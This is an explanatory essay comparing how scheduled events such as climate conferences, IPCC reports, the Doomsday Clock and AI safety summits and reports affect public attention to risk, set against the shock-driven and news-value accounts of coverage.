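# Do scheduled reports and summits create public attention to risk? Climate, nuclear, pandemic and AI calendars compared

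## Which risk events run on a calendar, and what attention means

Public attention to a risk is the amount of news space, online searching and political time it takes up. This attention rises and falls much faster than the danger does. Some changes follow scheduled events, such as report releases and summits, and others follow accidents, attacks and disasters. Climate change has had an international calendar since the 1990s, and governments and the United Nations have been building one for artificial intelligence since 2023. One hope behind such calendars is that regular dates will keep public attention on a slow-moving danger. *How COPs are organized*, by the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), lists "an opportunity to raise the level of attention" as one reason the convention's yearly conferences matter. Scholars of the news disagree about how far regular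 dates can sustain attention.

The next of those conferences, COP32, will run from 8 to 19 November 2027 in Addis Ababa, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, published a year ahead. The city expects more than 100,000 participants, and an Ethiopian government steering committee was at work by April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia ramps up preparation to host over 100,000 delegates for COP32* (2026). Editors can already assign reporters, book hotels and commission background pieces. They could not do that for the landslides and flash floods that killed hundreds of people in Nepal and Tibet in 2026, which Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) mentions, and they cannot do it for a breach of a company's computer systems, since intruders give no notice.

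COP32 is a scheduled event, meaning a report release, summit or announcement whose date outsiders know in advance, usually one of a series. The floods were a sudden event, whose date nobody could have known in advance. The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses a narrower term, "focusing event", for a sudden and harmful event that turns public and official attention to a problem. *Issue attention (Climate and Environment Coverage)* (Mahl and Guenther, 2021) also classifies climate conferences, G8 summits and even film premieres as focusing events. Birkland's usage is safer because the broader one puts scheduled and sudden events, which need to be compared, in the same category.

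### The calendars

The Conference of the Parties (COP) is the supreme decision-making body of the climate convention, which governments adopted in 1992. It first met in Berlin in 1995 and meets every year unless the Parties decide otherwise, according to the UNFCCC's *Conference of the Parties (COP)*. They have done so once, when the pandemic pushed the 2020 meeting into 2021, according to *What is COP?* from the University of Cambridge's sustainability institute (CISL). The Parties fix dates and venues by formal decision at an earlier session, and the host normally rotates among five UN regions. A meeting's actual end date and outcome are less predictable. COP31, in Antalya, Türkiye, was due to end on Friday 20 November 2026 but ran on to the Sunday and closed without an overarching deal, according to Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026).

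The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a UN body of 195 member governments. It reviews published research rather than doing its own. Volunteer scientists carry out the reviews, and the governments approve the results. Each assessment has three Working Group reports, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions, followed by a synthesis report. A full assessment takes five to seven years. The current one began in July 2023 and should end with a synthesis report by late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Seventh Assessment Report*.

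Smaller reports fill some of the gap. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, told journalists at the Science Media Centre (2026) in London that three were due in 2027, including one on cities. The dates of the larger reports are not yet set. In October 2026 the member governments failed to agree on them for the sixth time in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes the four options that remained after the meeting. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028, but the report on cutting emissions could come at any time between September 2028 and July 2029.

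Governments disagree over whether the IPCC's reports should be ready for the UN's 2028 review of progress on emissions. European and small-island states want them in time. India, China, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, among others, want longer, arguing that scientists in poorer countries cannot contribute properly at that pace. At a previous session, the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda argued that the timeline had been a formality in earlier rounds, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. The dispute brought the IPCC press coverage in October 2026, when it had no report to release, from both Reuters and AFP (*IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports*, 2026).

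The Doomsday Clock is a symbolic clock face on which midnight represents global catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, has published it since 1947 and now announces the setting each January. The setting does not have to change, so the announcement may contain little news. Official diplomacy on nuclear weapons and pandemics also follows a schedule, with Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences normally held every five years and the World Health Assembly each May.

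The AI calendar is much younger. The AI summit series, a set of intergovernmental meetings, began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva to follow in June 2027. A different government hosts each summit, and no treaty requires anyone to hold the next. The Bletchley meeting led to the International AI Safety Report, in which experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), which reports every year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments.

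| Event | Who sets the date | Interval | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP | Parties to the climate convention | Yearly | One postponement since 1995 |
| Doomsday Clock | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Yearly, in January | Firm; the *Bulletin* needs nobody's consent |
| International AI Safety Report | Bengio's group and the governments behind it | About yearly | Two full editions so far, in 2025 and 2026 |
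| UN AI panel's report | UN panel, under a General Assembly mandate | Yearly | Too new to judge |
| AI summit series | The next host government | Irregular, from about six to sixteen months | Depends on a volunteer |
| IPCC assessment | Member governments, by consensus | Every five to seven years | Working Group dates in dispute |
| Disaster, attack, accident, leak | Nobody | Irregular | No date at all |

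### Three kinds of attention

Researchers measure news coverage more often than any other kind of attention. *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World* (Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt, 2012) measures an issue's attention relative to that of other issues, because newspapers have limited pages and broadcasts have limited airtime, so only a few issues fit at once. If a website doubles its output but publishes only 50% more climate articles, its count of climate articles rises but their share of its output falls. Climate's share can also drop in a week when nothing about the climate has changed, because a war or an election took the space.

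Search interest is how often people look something up, usually as a proportion of all searches. It reflects what the public wants to know more closely than media coverage does, because editors choose what to print. Official attention is the time and resources governments give to a problem through debates, laws, new agencies, and the summits themselves.

These kinds of attention reinforce one another. Schäfer and colleagues cite agenda-setting research, which holds that the more coverage an issue gets, the more important it looks to the audience, other things being equal. But one kind can rise without the others. COP31 had 124,611 registered participants, the most in the conferences' history, and 3,645 media representatives covered it, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Those figures measure official attention and how heavily the press staffed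 the event. With that many reporters on site, articles will appear whether or not the public is curious. Public attention can also come first. After an alarming rumour, people may be searching for information hours before a newspaper has confirmed anything.

### Baseline, spike and persistence

The baseline is the level of coverage or searching expected in an ordinary week without the event. An attention spike is a short rise above the baseline, and persistence is the number of weeks attention stays above it after the event.

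Lochner, Stechemesser and Wenz (2024), in *Climate summits and protests have a strong impact on climate change media coverage in Germany*, used a regression model to separate the effects of different kinds of event on climate coverage in some nine million articles from nine German newspapers between 1990 and 2021. In an average week, 1.56% of the articles dealt with climate change. A UN climate conference (COP) added 0.80 percentage points in the week it opened. The effect was detectable from the week before the opening until three weeks after it, and totalled 2.6 points over those five weeks.

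For a newspaper that prints 1,000 articles a week, that means about 16 climate articles in an average week and 24 in the week the conference opens. The baseline is 16, the spike is 8 and the persistence is three weeks. Over the whole period, the conference adds roughly 26 articles. If a flood produced 26 extra articles in a single week and none afterwards, the total would be the same, but the spike would be more than three times as high and the persistence would be zero. Whether floods draw more attention than conferences therefore depends on whether attention means the total, the spike or the persistence.

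The 1.56% average also includes the conference weeks themselves, so coverage in an ordinary week is a little lower. It pools three decades as well, and Schäfer and colleagues found that climate coverage grew between 1996 and 2010 in all 27 countries they studied. Coverage varies even more between outlets than between years. Researchers at the University of Hamburg, in Climate Matters' *German Media* (2026), put climate change at 1.1% of German online coverage in the second quarter of 2026, with 4.4% at the public broadcaster's site tagesschau.de and 0.2% at the tabloid bild.de. Eight extra articles per 1,000 would therefore raise coverage by half from the average baseline of 16, but would take an outlet with bild.de's share from two to ten.

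### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of why attention fades comes from the American economist Anthony Downs. His *Up and down with ecology* (1972) argued that the American public rarely stays interested in any domestic problem for long, even a crucial one, and that interest moves through five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic series of events or something else alarms the public, which also becomes euphoric about society's ability to solve the problem soon. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. For example, cars cause congestion and smog, but millions of people go on buying them. In the fourth, interest declines because some people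 get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored, while a newer problem is usually entering its second stage. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the problem gets less attention, with "spasmodic recurrences of interest". Downs expected this cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are.

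Downs also expected the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm to outlive it, and a problem that had been through the cycle to keep a higher average level of attention than one the public had never discovered. Climate change fits this rather well, since its calendar of reports and meetings came out of the alarm and outlasted it. Schäfer and colleagues list a 1999 study by McComas and Shanahan of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, in which climate coverage was very low until 1987, rose sharply in 1988, peaked in 1989 and declined until 1994. Governments created the IPCC in 1988 and adopted the climate convention in 1992. The first COP met in 1995, after coverage in American newspapers had largely subsided.

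Downs relied on his own observation and counted nothing. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea on official attention by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this organisational activity had a clear peak decade, which came either while public concern was highest or just after. Activity then fell, but stayed above its earlier level. In the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s and rose clearly afterwards, it was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before. So official attention can stay up while public interest falls. Because the study groups events by decade, it cannot show the effect of a single week.

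Downs did not explain when public attention to a problem recurs. If attention normally fades, can scheduled events bring it back?

### Three views of what brings attention back

One view is that scheduled events can create public attention to risk. A fixed date is said to give journalists a reason to run a story and to give newsrooms and campaigners time to prepare, so coverage should rise each time the event comes round, even in years when little happens at it. Another view is that attention follows shocks. People and officials turn to a risk when it has just hurt somebody, and a conference mostly collects attention that a disaster has already aroused. Others think the timing of either matters less than news value, and that editors choose stories for conflict, surprise and famous people. They would expect an IPCC report to be the top story in one cycle and get little coverage in the next,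 and a COP that collapses to get more coverage than one that ends smoothly.

The views differ most over the uneventful instalments of a series, such as a January when the Doomsday Clock stays put. If those instalments still lift coverage well above the baseline, the date itself must be drawing attention. The views also differ on how long the effect lasts, since a spike that is gone within a week does little to counter the fading of attention that Downs described. They differ too on whether the extra articles deal with the risk or merely with the meeting. It is also uncertain whether search interest follows press coverage. AI is harder to judge because four summits make a very short series, and each took place amid product launches and incidents that would have put AI in the news anyway.

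## The view that a fixed calendar creates attention

Newspapers and news programmes come out on schedule whether or not anything important has happened, so editors always have space to fill, and an event with a known date is an easy way to fill it. The American historian Daniel Boorstin argued in *The Image* (1961) that readers expect and even demand that the morning paper bring them "momentous events since the night before". Fires and discoveries do not happen often enough to meet this demand, so politicians, companies and reporters stage what he called pseudo-events.

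### Events made for the news

An online essay, *Pseudo-Events & Extravagances*, reprints Boorstin's four-part definition of a pseudo-event. Somebody has planned or provoked the event. The planner's main aim is to get it reported, so its "success is measured by how widely it is reported". Its meaning is ambiguous, and much of the interest lies in wondering what the organisers intended. It also usually helps to make its own claim true. Boorstin's example is a hotel that becomes a distinguished institution by calling itself one at its thirtieth-anniversary celebration. The celebration gets into the paper although the hotel's only news is a date.

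Among the events on the risk calendars, the January setting of the Doomsday Clock comes closest to Boorstin's pseudo-event. No treaty or law depends on it, and it would be pointless if nobody reported it. Governments at a COP would have to negotiate even without cameras, though the leaders' speeches and group photographs at the opening are largely for the press. Boorstin disliked pseudo-events and thought they put a "thicket of unreality" between people and the facts. A campaigner can accept his description and still argue that a real danger may deserve a date of its own, since even a hotel can get coverage for its anniversary.

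The sociologists Harvey Molotch and Marilyn Lester sorted events differently in *News as Purposive Behavior* (1974), by whether somebody had brought the event about on purpose and whether the same people then promoted it to the press. They called an event "routine" if both were true, as with a minister's announcement, and an accident if neither was, as with an oil spill. They argued that powerful people have habitual access to the news because their everyday work already counts as news. Governments and the UN have this access, which gives their summits an advantage over a small charity's conference on the same subject.

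Dayan and Katz (1992), in *Media Events*, extend the argument to audiences. They studied occasions such as the moon landings and the wedding of Prince Charles and Lady Diana, which broadcasters interrupted their normal programmes to show live. Their definition requires events to be planned, so it excludes the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They argue that advance notice gives broadcasters and audiences time to prepare. Viewers in the United States and elsewhere heard about the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics for more than four years beforehand, and people planned company and food around such broadcasts.

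But risk events fit this theory badly. Dayan and Katz require every element of their definition, including interrupted schedules, reverent presenters and an enormous audience. Television channels do not interrupt their schedules for an IPCC report. Dayan and Katz also accept that some planned occasions fail to interest the public and that broadcasters refuse to give others the full treatment. One of their main examples, the Egyptian president Anwar el-Sadat's flight to Jerusalem in 1977, suggests that long notice matters less than what happens on the day, since viewers had only a few days' notice of the exact time of his arrival.

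### From a date in the diary to a week of coverage

The more practical argument is that scheduled events are easier for newsrooms to cover. *Making News by Doing Work* (Tuchman, 1973) reports on just over two years of watching journalists at an American television station and a daily newspaper with a circulation of about 250,000. Sudden events were difficult to staff. Outside two short periods in the late afternoon and evening, the television station had few reporters and no camera operators in reserve, so covering a fire could mean paying overtime or pulling a crew off another story. When organisers announced an event beforehand, the editor could plan the coverage and know, for example, that a certain reporter would be at a trial a week from Tuesday. Reporters could also write the yearly "February stories", for Washington's birthday, Lincoln's birthday and Valentine's Day, days before they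 ran.

Tuchman's study shows why a known date makes a story easier to cover, but not that the date makes an editor want the story. She assumed that journalists had already judged the events newsworthy and asked only how they then handled them. A date also gives an event little advantage if competing events have dates too. The journalists she watched received more and more news releases, most of which could pass as legitimate news. Predictability can make coverage less thorough, because a reporter who already knows how a hearing will go may look in only to check that nothing unexpected has happened.

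On this view, a fixed date also lets people other than journalists plan around an event. Campaigners and researchers hold back their reports until the week when reporters will be looking for material, and ministers want something to announce when they arrive. Campaigners then criticise the announcements, and the reporters already there cover the criticism. In this way, coverage can grow well beyond the official proceedings.

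Part of this happened in the two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, which opened on 1 November 2023. On 19 October the *Financial Times* published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman 2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They explicitly offered their proposal as support for the summit's discussions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon made a similar call, and IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* mentioned Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal in reporting his call. On 26 October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government 2023) that the following week he would propose an expert panel inspired by the IPCC. A longer version of Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal came out the next day, and on 2 November the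 countries at the summit agreed to a report.

That sequence shows people timing their releases to a date, but not how much extra attention resulted. Without the summit, Suleyman and Schmidt might have published the same article in September or December, in which case the summit changed only the timing. The same doubt applies to any crowded conference week. If a campaign group releases its one big annual report during the COP instead of in March, the conference week looks busier, but the year's total has not changed.

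### A spike or a higher baseline

People who expect a calendar to create attention may be making either of two claims. The spike claim is that coverage or searches rise around each date and then fall back. The baseline claim is that repeating the event every year raises attention in the ordinary weeks between dates. A calendar could produce spikes without raising the baseline, and only a higher baseline would help much with a danger that persists all year.

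Comparing conference weeks with ordinary weeks could miss most of the attention that conferences create. Lochner and colleagues estimate that a German newspaper printing 1,000 articles a week carries about 26 extra climate articles over the five weeks around a COP. If decades of conferences had also added one climate article to each of the other 47 weeks of the year, that would be 47 more articles, nearly twice as many as the conference itself brings. The comparison would miss all 47 because the ordinary weeks would have risen too.

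Tuchman's category of "continuing news" suggests how the baseline might rise. Journalists used the term for a series of stories on one subject, such as a bill on its way through Congress. A reporter who follows a bill learns who matters on each committee and what comes next, and so can see a story in a minor amendment that an outsider would not have noticed. Regular climate or AI meetings could give newsrooms a reason to keep a specialist reporter, who would then also cover the subject between meetings. The coverage of the IPCC's quarrel over its timetable in October 2026 looks like an example, because a delayed report means little to readers or editors who have never heard of the earlier ones.

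There are reasons to doubt the baseline claim, though. Anthony Downs explains fading interest partly by boredom, and a series that returns every year on much the same terms may bore people. A calendar could even lower the baseline if editors hold climate stories for the COP and feel they have covered the subject once it ends. The claim is also much harder to test. Coverage of a risk may grow over twenty years because the risk has grown, more companies and laws are involved, or disasters have become more frequent. Showing that the calendar was responsible would require a comparison with a similar risk that had no calendar, and there are few good candidates.

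### What the founders of the AI calendar wanted

The people who proposed regular reports on AI in 2023 mostly wanted to improve governments' understanding of AI, not draw attention to it. Suleyman and Schmidt thought AI already had plenty of attention, describing an "extraordinary public, business and now political response" that had put the subject at the top of policymakers' in-trays for the first time. They worried about lawmakers' "basic lack of understanding" of how fast AI was developing and where the main risks lay. They wanted an International Panel on AI Safety to give governments impartial assessments at regular intervals, as the IPCC does for climate. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the same plan at greater length. Its seven signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive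 of the AI company Anthropic.

Governments gave similar reasons. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which created what became the International AI Safety Report, describes a summary of existing research to "help to inform both international and domestic policy making". The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the UN AI panel to give governments one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report". Before the panel's preliminary report was presented in Geneva in July 2026, the United Nations (2026) called it the beginning of "an annual scientific contribution" to cooperation on AI governance.

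All of them had a good reason for repetition unrelated to press coverage. AI changes quickly, so a report from 2023 is a poor guide to the systems of 2026. Sunak said that shared understanding should evolve as the risks did. An annual report that officials read would serve that purpose even if no newspaper mentioned it.

In these documents, the public is usually a second audience for the same information. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that politicians "(and the public)" needed to know what they were regulating, and Suleyman and colleagues wanted to "inform policymakers and the public". António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, told reporters in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that the panel's first report was going to every government and was "open to the public". Promising to make a report available is much less ambitious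 than promising that people will notice it. The two proposals from Suleyman's group and the Bletchley statement contain no forecast of more news coverage.

The launches came closer to the attention view than the mandates did. In January 2025 the UK government announced the first full International AI Safety Report under a headline that called it a "global handbook on AI safety" and mentioned the following month's Paris summit. The UN panel released its report at a press conference five days before the Global Dialogue opened, and one of its two chairs, Maria Ressa, is a journalist. *Pseudo‐Events and Photo Opportunities*, a scholarly entry on Boorstin's idea, gives press conferences as a standard example of a pseudo-event. The organisers evidently wanted the reports to be noticed on the day, but it would be a stretch to say they had a theory about public attention over the following decade.

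Some of their choices probably made coverage harder to get. Suleyman and colleagues listed "minimizing entanglement with politics" among their design principles. According to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, the UN panel made no policy recommendations so that its evidence would not become politicised. Avoiding politics may help governments that disagree about regulation accept the same evidence, but it also leaves reporters with no demand to put in the headline and no opponent to call for a reply. If the AI reports get little coverage, they may still be doing what their founders intended, but they would be weak evidence that a calendar can hold the public's attention.

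### What the view predicts

If a fixed calendar creates attention, coverage should rise even for the dull instalments, and it should often start to rise before the event, while newsrooms and campaigners are preparing. A disaster cannot produce that early rise. If the date moves, the rise should move with it. The UN AI panel reported in July 2026, but its next report is meant to feed a Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, so any yearly rise in coverage of AI risk that the panel causes should move from July to May. The postponement of the 2020 COP is hard to use as a test for climate, because the pandemic that delayed it was also filling the news.

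If a fixed calendar creates attention, later reports and summits should get about as much coverage as earlier ones. If coverage falls from one summit to the next despite similar preparation, novelty probably explained much of the earlier attention. Total coverage for the year should also rise. An unusually quiet month after a busy conference week would suggest that editors and campaigners had only rescheduled their stories.

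Predictions about search interest are weaker. Tuchman, like Molotch and Lester, explains why organisations produce news about planned events, but neither account gives much reason to expect the public to search for more. Only Dayan and Katz describe audiences who look forward to the day, and they had weddings and Olympic Games in mind. A large rise in articles with no rise in searches would therefore fit the newsroom version of this view quite well, but it would suggest that the calendar does not make people curious.

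If the baseline claim is right, attention in weeks far from any scheduled event should rise over successive reports or summits, and faster than it does for comparable risks without a calendar. Testing this requires a long series of events, so for AI the spike claim is the only one that can be tested much yet.

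## The view that shocks drive attention

Newsrooms can prepare for a summit months ahead, yet a disaster that comes without warning often gets far more coverage. People who think shocks drive attention conclude that advance notice matters little, and that coverage of a meeting depends mostly on how recently the risk has hurt somebody or come close to it. Much of the work behind this view was done by political scientists who mainly wanted to know why governments act, so a good deal of the evidence concerns officials' attention rather than the public's.

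### What counts as a focusing event

The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984. He used it loosely, for a crisis or disaster but also for a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland wanted a version that researchers could measure, and his 1997 definition sets five conditions. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, goes through them.

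The event must be fairly rare and sudden. An earthquake comes without warning, and a hurricane gives a few days' notice. The event must do harm or show that harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify. The harm must fall, or threaten to fall, on a particular area or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time, which gives officials little chance to settle on a response in private.

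An IPCC report describes future harm and comes out only every few years, but it fails the other conditions. It takes years to write, it covers the whole planet, and member governments approve the results before the public sees them. By this definition a scheduled event cannot be a focusing event, however much coverage it gets. Many disasters do not become focusing events either. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which disasters will draw much attention.

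Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reported that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Some also led interest groups to mobilise, and groups often tried to widen or contain the argument. The reaction depended on the kind of event and on who was already active in the field. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings after each earthquake, but hurricanes had few such advocates.

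### Kingdon's open window

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams: the problems that compete for officials' attention, the policies that specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as which party governs and what officials think the public wants. When the streams come together, advocates get a short "window of opportunity" to push a policy through. A disaster can open the window by forcing a problem onto the agenda, but somebody must already have a policy to offer.

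The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, when Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill law. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year, and DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking the deadlock.

Scheduled reports still have a role in Kingdon's account, because he also listed indicators, meaning statistics that track a problem, among the ways officials learn that a problem exists. IPCC reports and the International AI Safety Report supply such indicators. Kingdon thought indicators often could not win attention by themselves and that problems "need a little push". On that reading, a yearly report keeps the evidence up to date until a shock makes officials want it. This would suit the people who proposed the AI reports in 2023, since they mostly hoped to inform governments.

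According to Mowl's summary for an MIT course, Kingdon found transport policy more sensitive to crises than health policy. He explained this partly by saying that people mention crises more when the harm is concentrated. A plane crash kills many people in one place on one day, while most people who die in a heatwave die separately, at home or in hospital, so climate change may often resemble health more than transport.

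Even a visible disaster may not open a policy window. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events rarely did, and that governments acted only after experiencing several. School shootings in the United States regularly capture the political agenda but seldom lead to new policy, because rival groups fill the debate with competing explanations.

### From alarm to patrol

Boydstun's *Making the News* (2013) gives a similar explanation for press coverage, based partly on a decade of front-page stories in the *New York Times*. News organisations rush to cover a breaking story in "alarm mode", then stay with the subject in "patrol mode", examining the policy questions behind it until the next big story breaks. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, reporters who had come to cover the flooding stayed for weeks and investigated unequal housing and the failures of the federal emergency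 agency. Boydstun argues that, as a result of this pattern, a few issues get most of the coverage while others get none.

Outlets also publish follow-up stories more readily. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023), a study of sudden surges in coverage, proposes that heavy coverage of an event leads an outlet's editors and reporters to consider the subject more newsworthy.

This suggests how a shock could raise coverage of a scheduled meeting. Suppose engineers hold an international conference on dam safety every October. In an ordinary year, most editors would leave it to the trade press. If a dam bursts in September and kills hundreds of people, ministers have to explain themselves at the conference, though its agenda may not have changed. Newspapers now have a reporter who knows about dams and readers who know about the disaster. A COP that opens soon after severe floods could gain coverage in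 the same way.

Supporters of the calendar could reply that the dam story might have ended in September if there had been no conference to cover. Both sides may be right, since a shock may create the interest and a date may give reporters a reason to return to it. In that case, neither would draw much attention alone.

Patrol mode also requires a gap before the next alarm, because shocks compete for attention with one another as well as with meetings. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm*, American news has had so many major events since January 2025 that it is hard for any story to hold attention. Coverage surged after federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, but news outlets quickly moved on.

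### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its core melted. The accident fits Birkland's definition well. It was sudden and rare, it threatened a particular area, and although it killed nobody, it showed that a much worse accident was possible. By 31 March, more than 300 out-of-town reporters had reached Harrisburg, the state capital, and the *New York Times* had four stories about the plant on its front page.

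Coverage diminished after about ten days, according to the reference publisher EBSCO (2023), although local mistrust of the plant's owner and the regulators lasted longer. Opponents of nuclear power began planning a national protest three weeks after the accident and held it in Washington on 6 May. More than 200 consumer, labour, environmental and political organisations sponsored the protest, the city's largest demonstration since the Vietnam War, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Three Mile Island Accident Exposes the Risks of Nuclear Power* (1979).

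The protest was a scheduled event, and it brought reporters back to nuclear power more than five weeks after the accident. The same organisations probably could not have drawn such a crowd in February, before the accident. But without a scheduled protest, reporters would have had less reason to return to the subject in May.

Public opinion also moved with the news, though the Three Mile Island accident does not explain all of the change. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted the sociologist Alan Mazur, who saw "considerable documentation" that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting. Gamson and Modigliani (1989) studied how television news, magazines, cartoons and opinion columns discussed nuclear power from 1945 onwards. They noted that public support was already falling before the accident and rebounded once the burst of publicity had died out.

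### Risks that build up slowly

Many risks never produce such a clear-cut shock. DeLeo and colleagues found that even COVID-19 met only two of Birkland's conditions, rarity and harm. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the *New York Times* first covered it on 6 January. Widespread coverage began only in February and March, when American health officials had already been preparing for weeks. The virus also spread beyond any one area. Yet the pandemic then dominated the news and Congress as completely as any sudden disaster could have.

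The same paper compared the number of cases in several disease outbreaks with the number of *New York Times* stories and Congressional Record entries in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 cases were associated with large increases in both. The paper reports that stories increased by more than 300% for every 1.7 million or so additional cases, but it appears to treat a coefficient from a logarithmic model as a percentage. The usual conversion would give a roughly thirtyfold increase. Neither figure is very reliable, because the estimate is based on nine months of the pandemic.

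The avian influenza result is harder to reconcile with the view that attention needs a shock, because officials were discussing a pandemic that had not happened. About eight additional human cases in a quarter were associated with roughly a third more entries in the Congressional Record, but with no clear increase in newspaper stories.

DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum. When cases accumulate quickly, the statistics can have much the same effect as a sudden disaster. They also suggest that during the pandemic, milestones such as 100,000 deaths drew more attention than the steady increase between them.

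Climate change builds up far more slowly than a pandemic, and the disasters it worsens also have other causes. A newspaper can cover a flood for a week without mentioning the climate. Coverage of floods would then rise while coverage of climate change did not, which is why Lochner and colleagues included extreme weather in their German study. Similarly, editors can treat AI incidents, several of which have occurred in 2026, as ordinary computer break-ins.

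In an unfinished conference paper, Birkland (2019) came to doubt that a definite time and place make an event's causes and solutions less ambiguous. Good reporting can explain some of what an event leaves unclear. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judged that coverage of radiation was better after the 2011 Fukushima accident than after Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, partly because newspapers had more room online for background, although television coverage still had problems.

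Nuclear war is a harder case for this view, because the shock that would prove the danger is the war itself. Attention would have to come from near misses. Governments often keep those secret, so the public may hear of one only decades later, when it is too old to draw much attention.

### How coverage should behave if shocks drive it

If shocks drive attention, coverage should jump when a shock happens, without rising beforehand as newsrooms prepare. Searches should jump at about the same time, because the public learns of the event when officials do. Attention should then fall within weeks unless another shock follows. During a long period without shocks, it should keep falling even if every report and summit takes place on schedule.

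On this view, coverage of the same meeting should vary widely from year to year, depending on what happened in the months before it. An uneventful COP or Doomsday Clock announcement in a quiet year should barely raise coverage above the baseline. Moving a meeting from July to May should affect coverage only if it changes how soon the meeting follows a shock.

A fair test has to compare four situations: a meeting after a shock, a meeting in a quiet period, a shock with no meeting after it, and a period with neither. If meetings add coverage only after a shock, they help prolong attention that they could not have created. If they add the same amount in quiet periods, they create attention without a shock.

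Researchers would also need to list the shocks before looking at the coverage. A flood, heatwave or storm nearly always happens somewhere in the weeks before a COP, so anyone who starts from a well-covered conference will find a disaster to explain the coverage. They can also dismiss the disasters that came before poorly covered conferences as potential focusing events that never drew attention.

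## The view that news value decides, whatever the date

A royal wedding can fill the newspapers for a week although everybody has known the date for months and it harms nobody. A landslide that kills dozens of people in a distant country may get one paragraph. Some scholars of the news therefore think that coverage depends mainly on news value, meaning any feature of a story, such as conflict, surprise or a famous name, that makes editors more likely to run it. They think neither a known date nor a sudden shock matters much in itself. On this view, a date gives editors an opportunity to run a story, and they decide whether to take it based on what happens that day.

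The view can explain much of the evidence about shocks. Disasters are unexpected, harmful and easy to film, and editors would have the same reasons to cover a summit with those features. The view also addresses a question that Tuchman left aside, which is why editors want a story at all.

In *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents*, Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues (2023) used software to match about 13,000 proposals before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, with articles in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The newspaper covered between one and three of the 50 to 60 proposals at a typical meeting. All the proposals at a meeting had the same date, so the date cannot explain why the *Chronicle* picked some over others. But the number it covered per meeting hardly changed in ten years. Perhaps the regular meetings led to a small, steady amount of coverage, and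 news value decided which proposals got it.

### The lists of news values

The best-known list of factors that help an event become news comes from two Norwegian peace researchers, Galtung and Ruge (1965). *The Structure of Foreign News* compares following world events to turning a radio dial and stopping at signals that are strong, clear, familiar or unexpected. It proposes twelve factors. Eight should apply in any culture, including the event's size, clarity and unexpectedness, and whether the subject is already in the news. The other four apply at least in "the northwestern corner of the world": powerful countries, powerful people, a story that reporters can tell as the acts of particular people, and harm.

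Galtung and Ruge gave an event one point for each of 12 factors it met, and expected events with higher scores to become news more often. An event weak on one factor could make up for it with another. If six points were enough, an event could score exactly six in 924 ways.

Galtung and Ruge expected regular events to attract much less attention than unexpected ones, other things being equal, and added that this was "probably well known to the planners of summit meetings". They also expected rare events to attract more attention, which should help an IPCC assessment more than a yearly conference.

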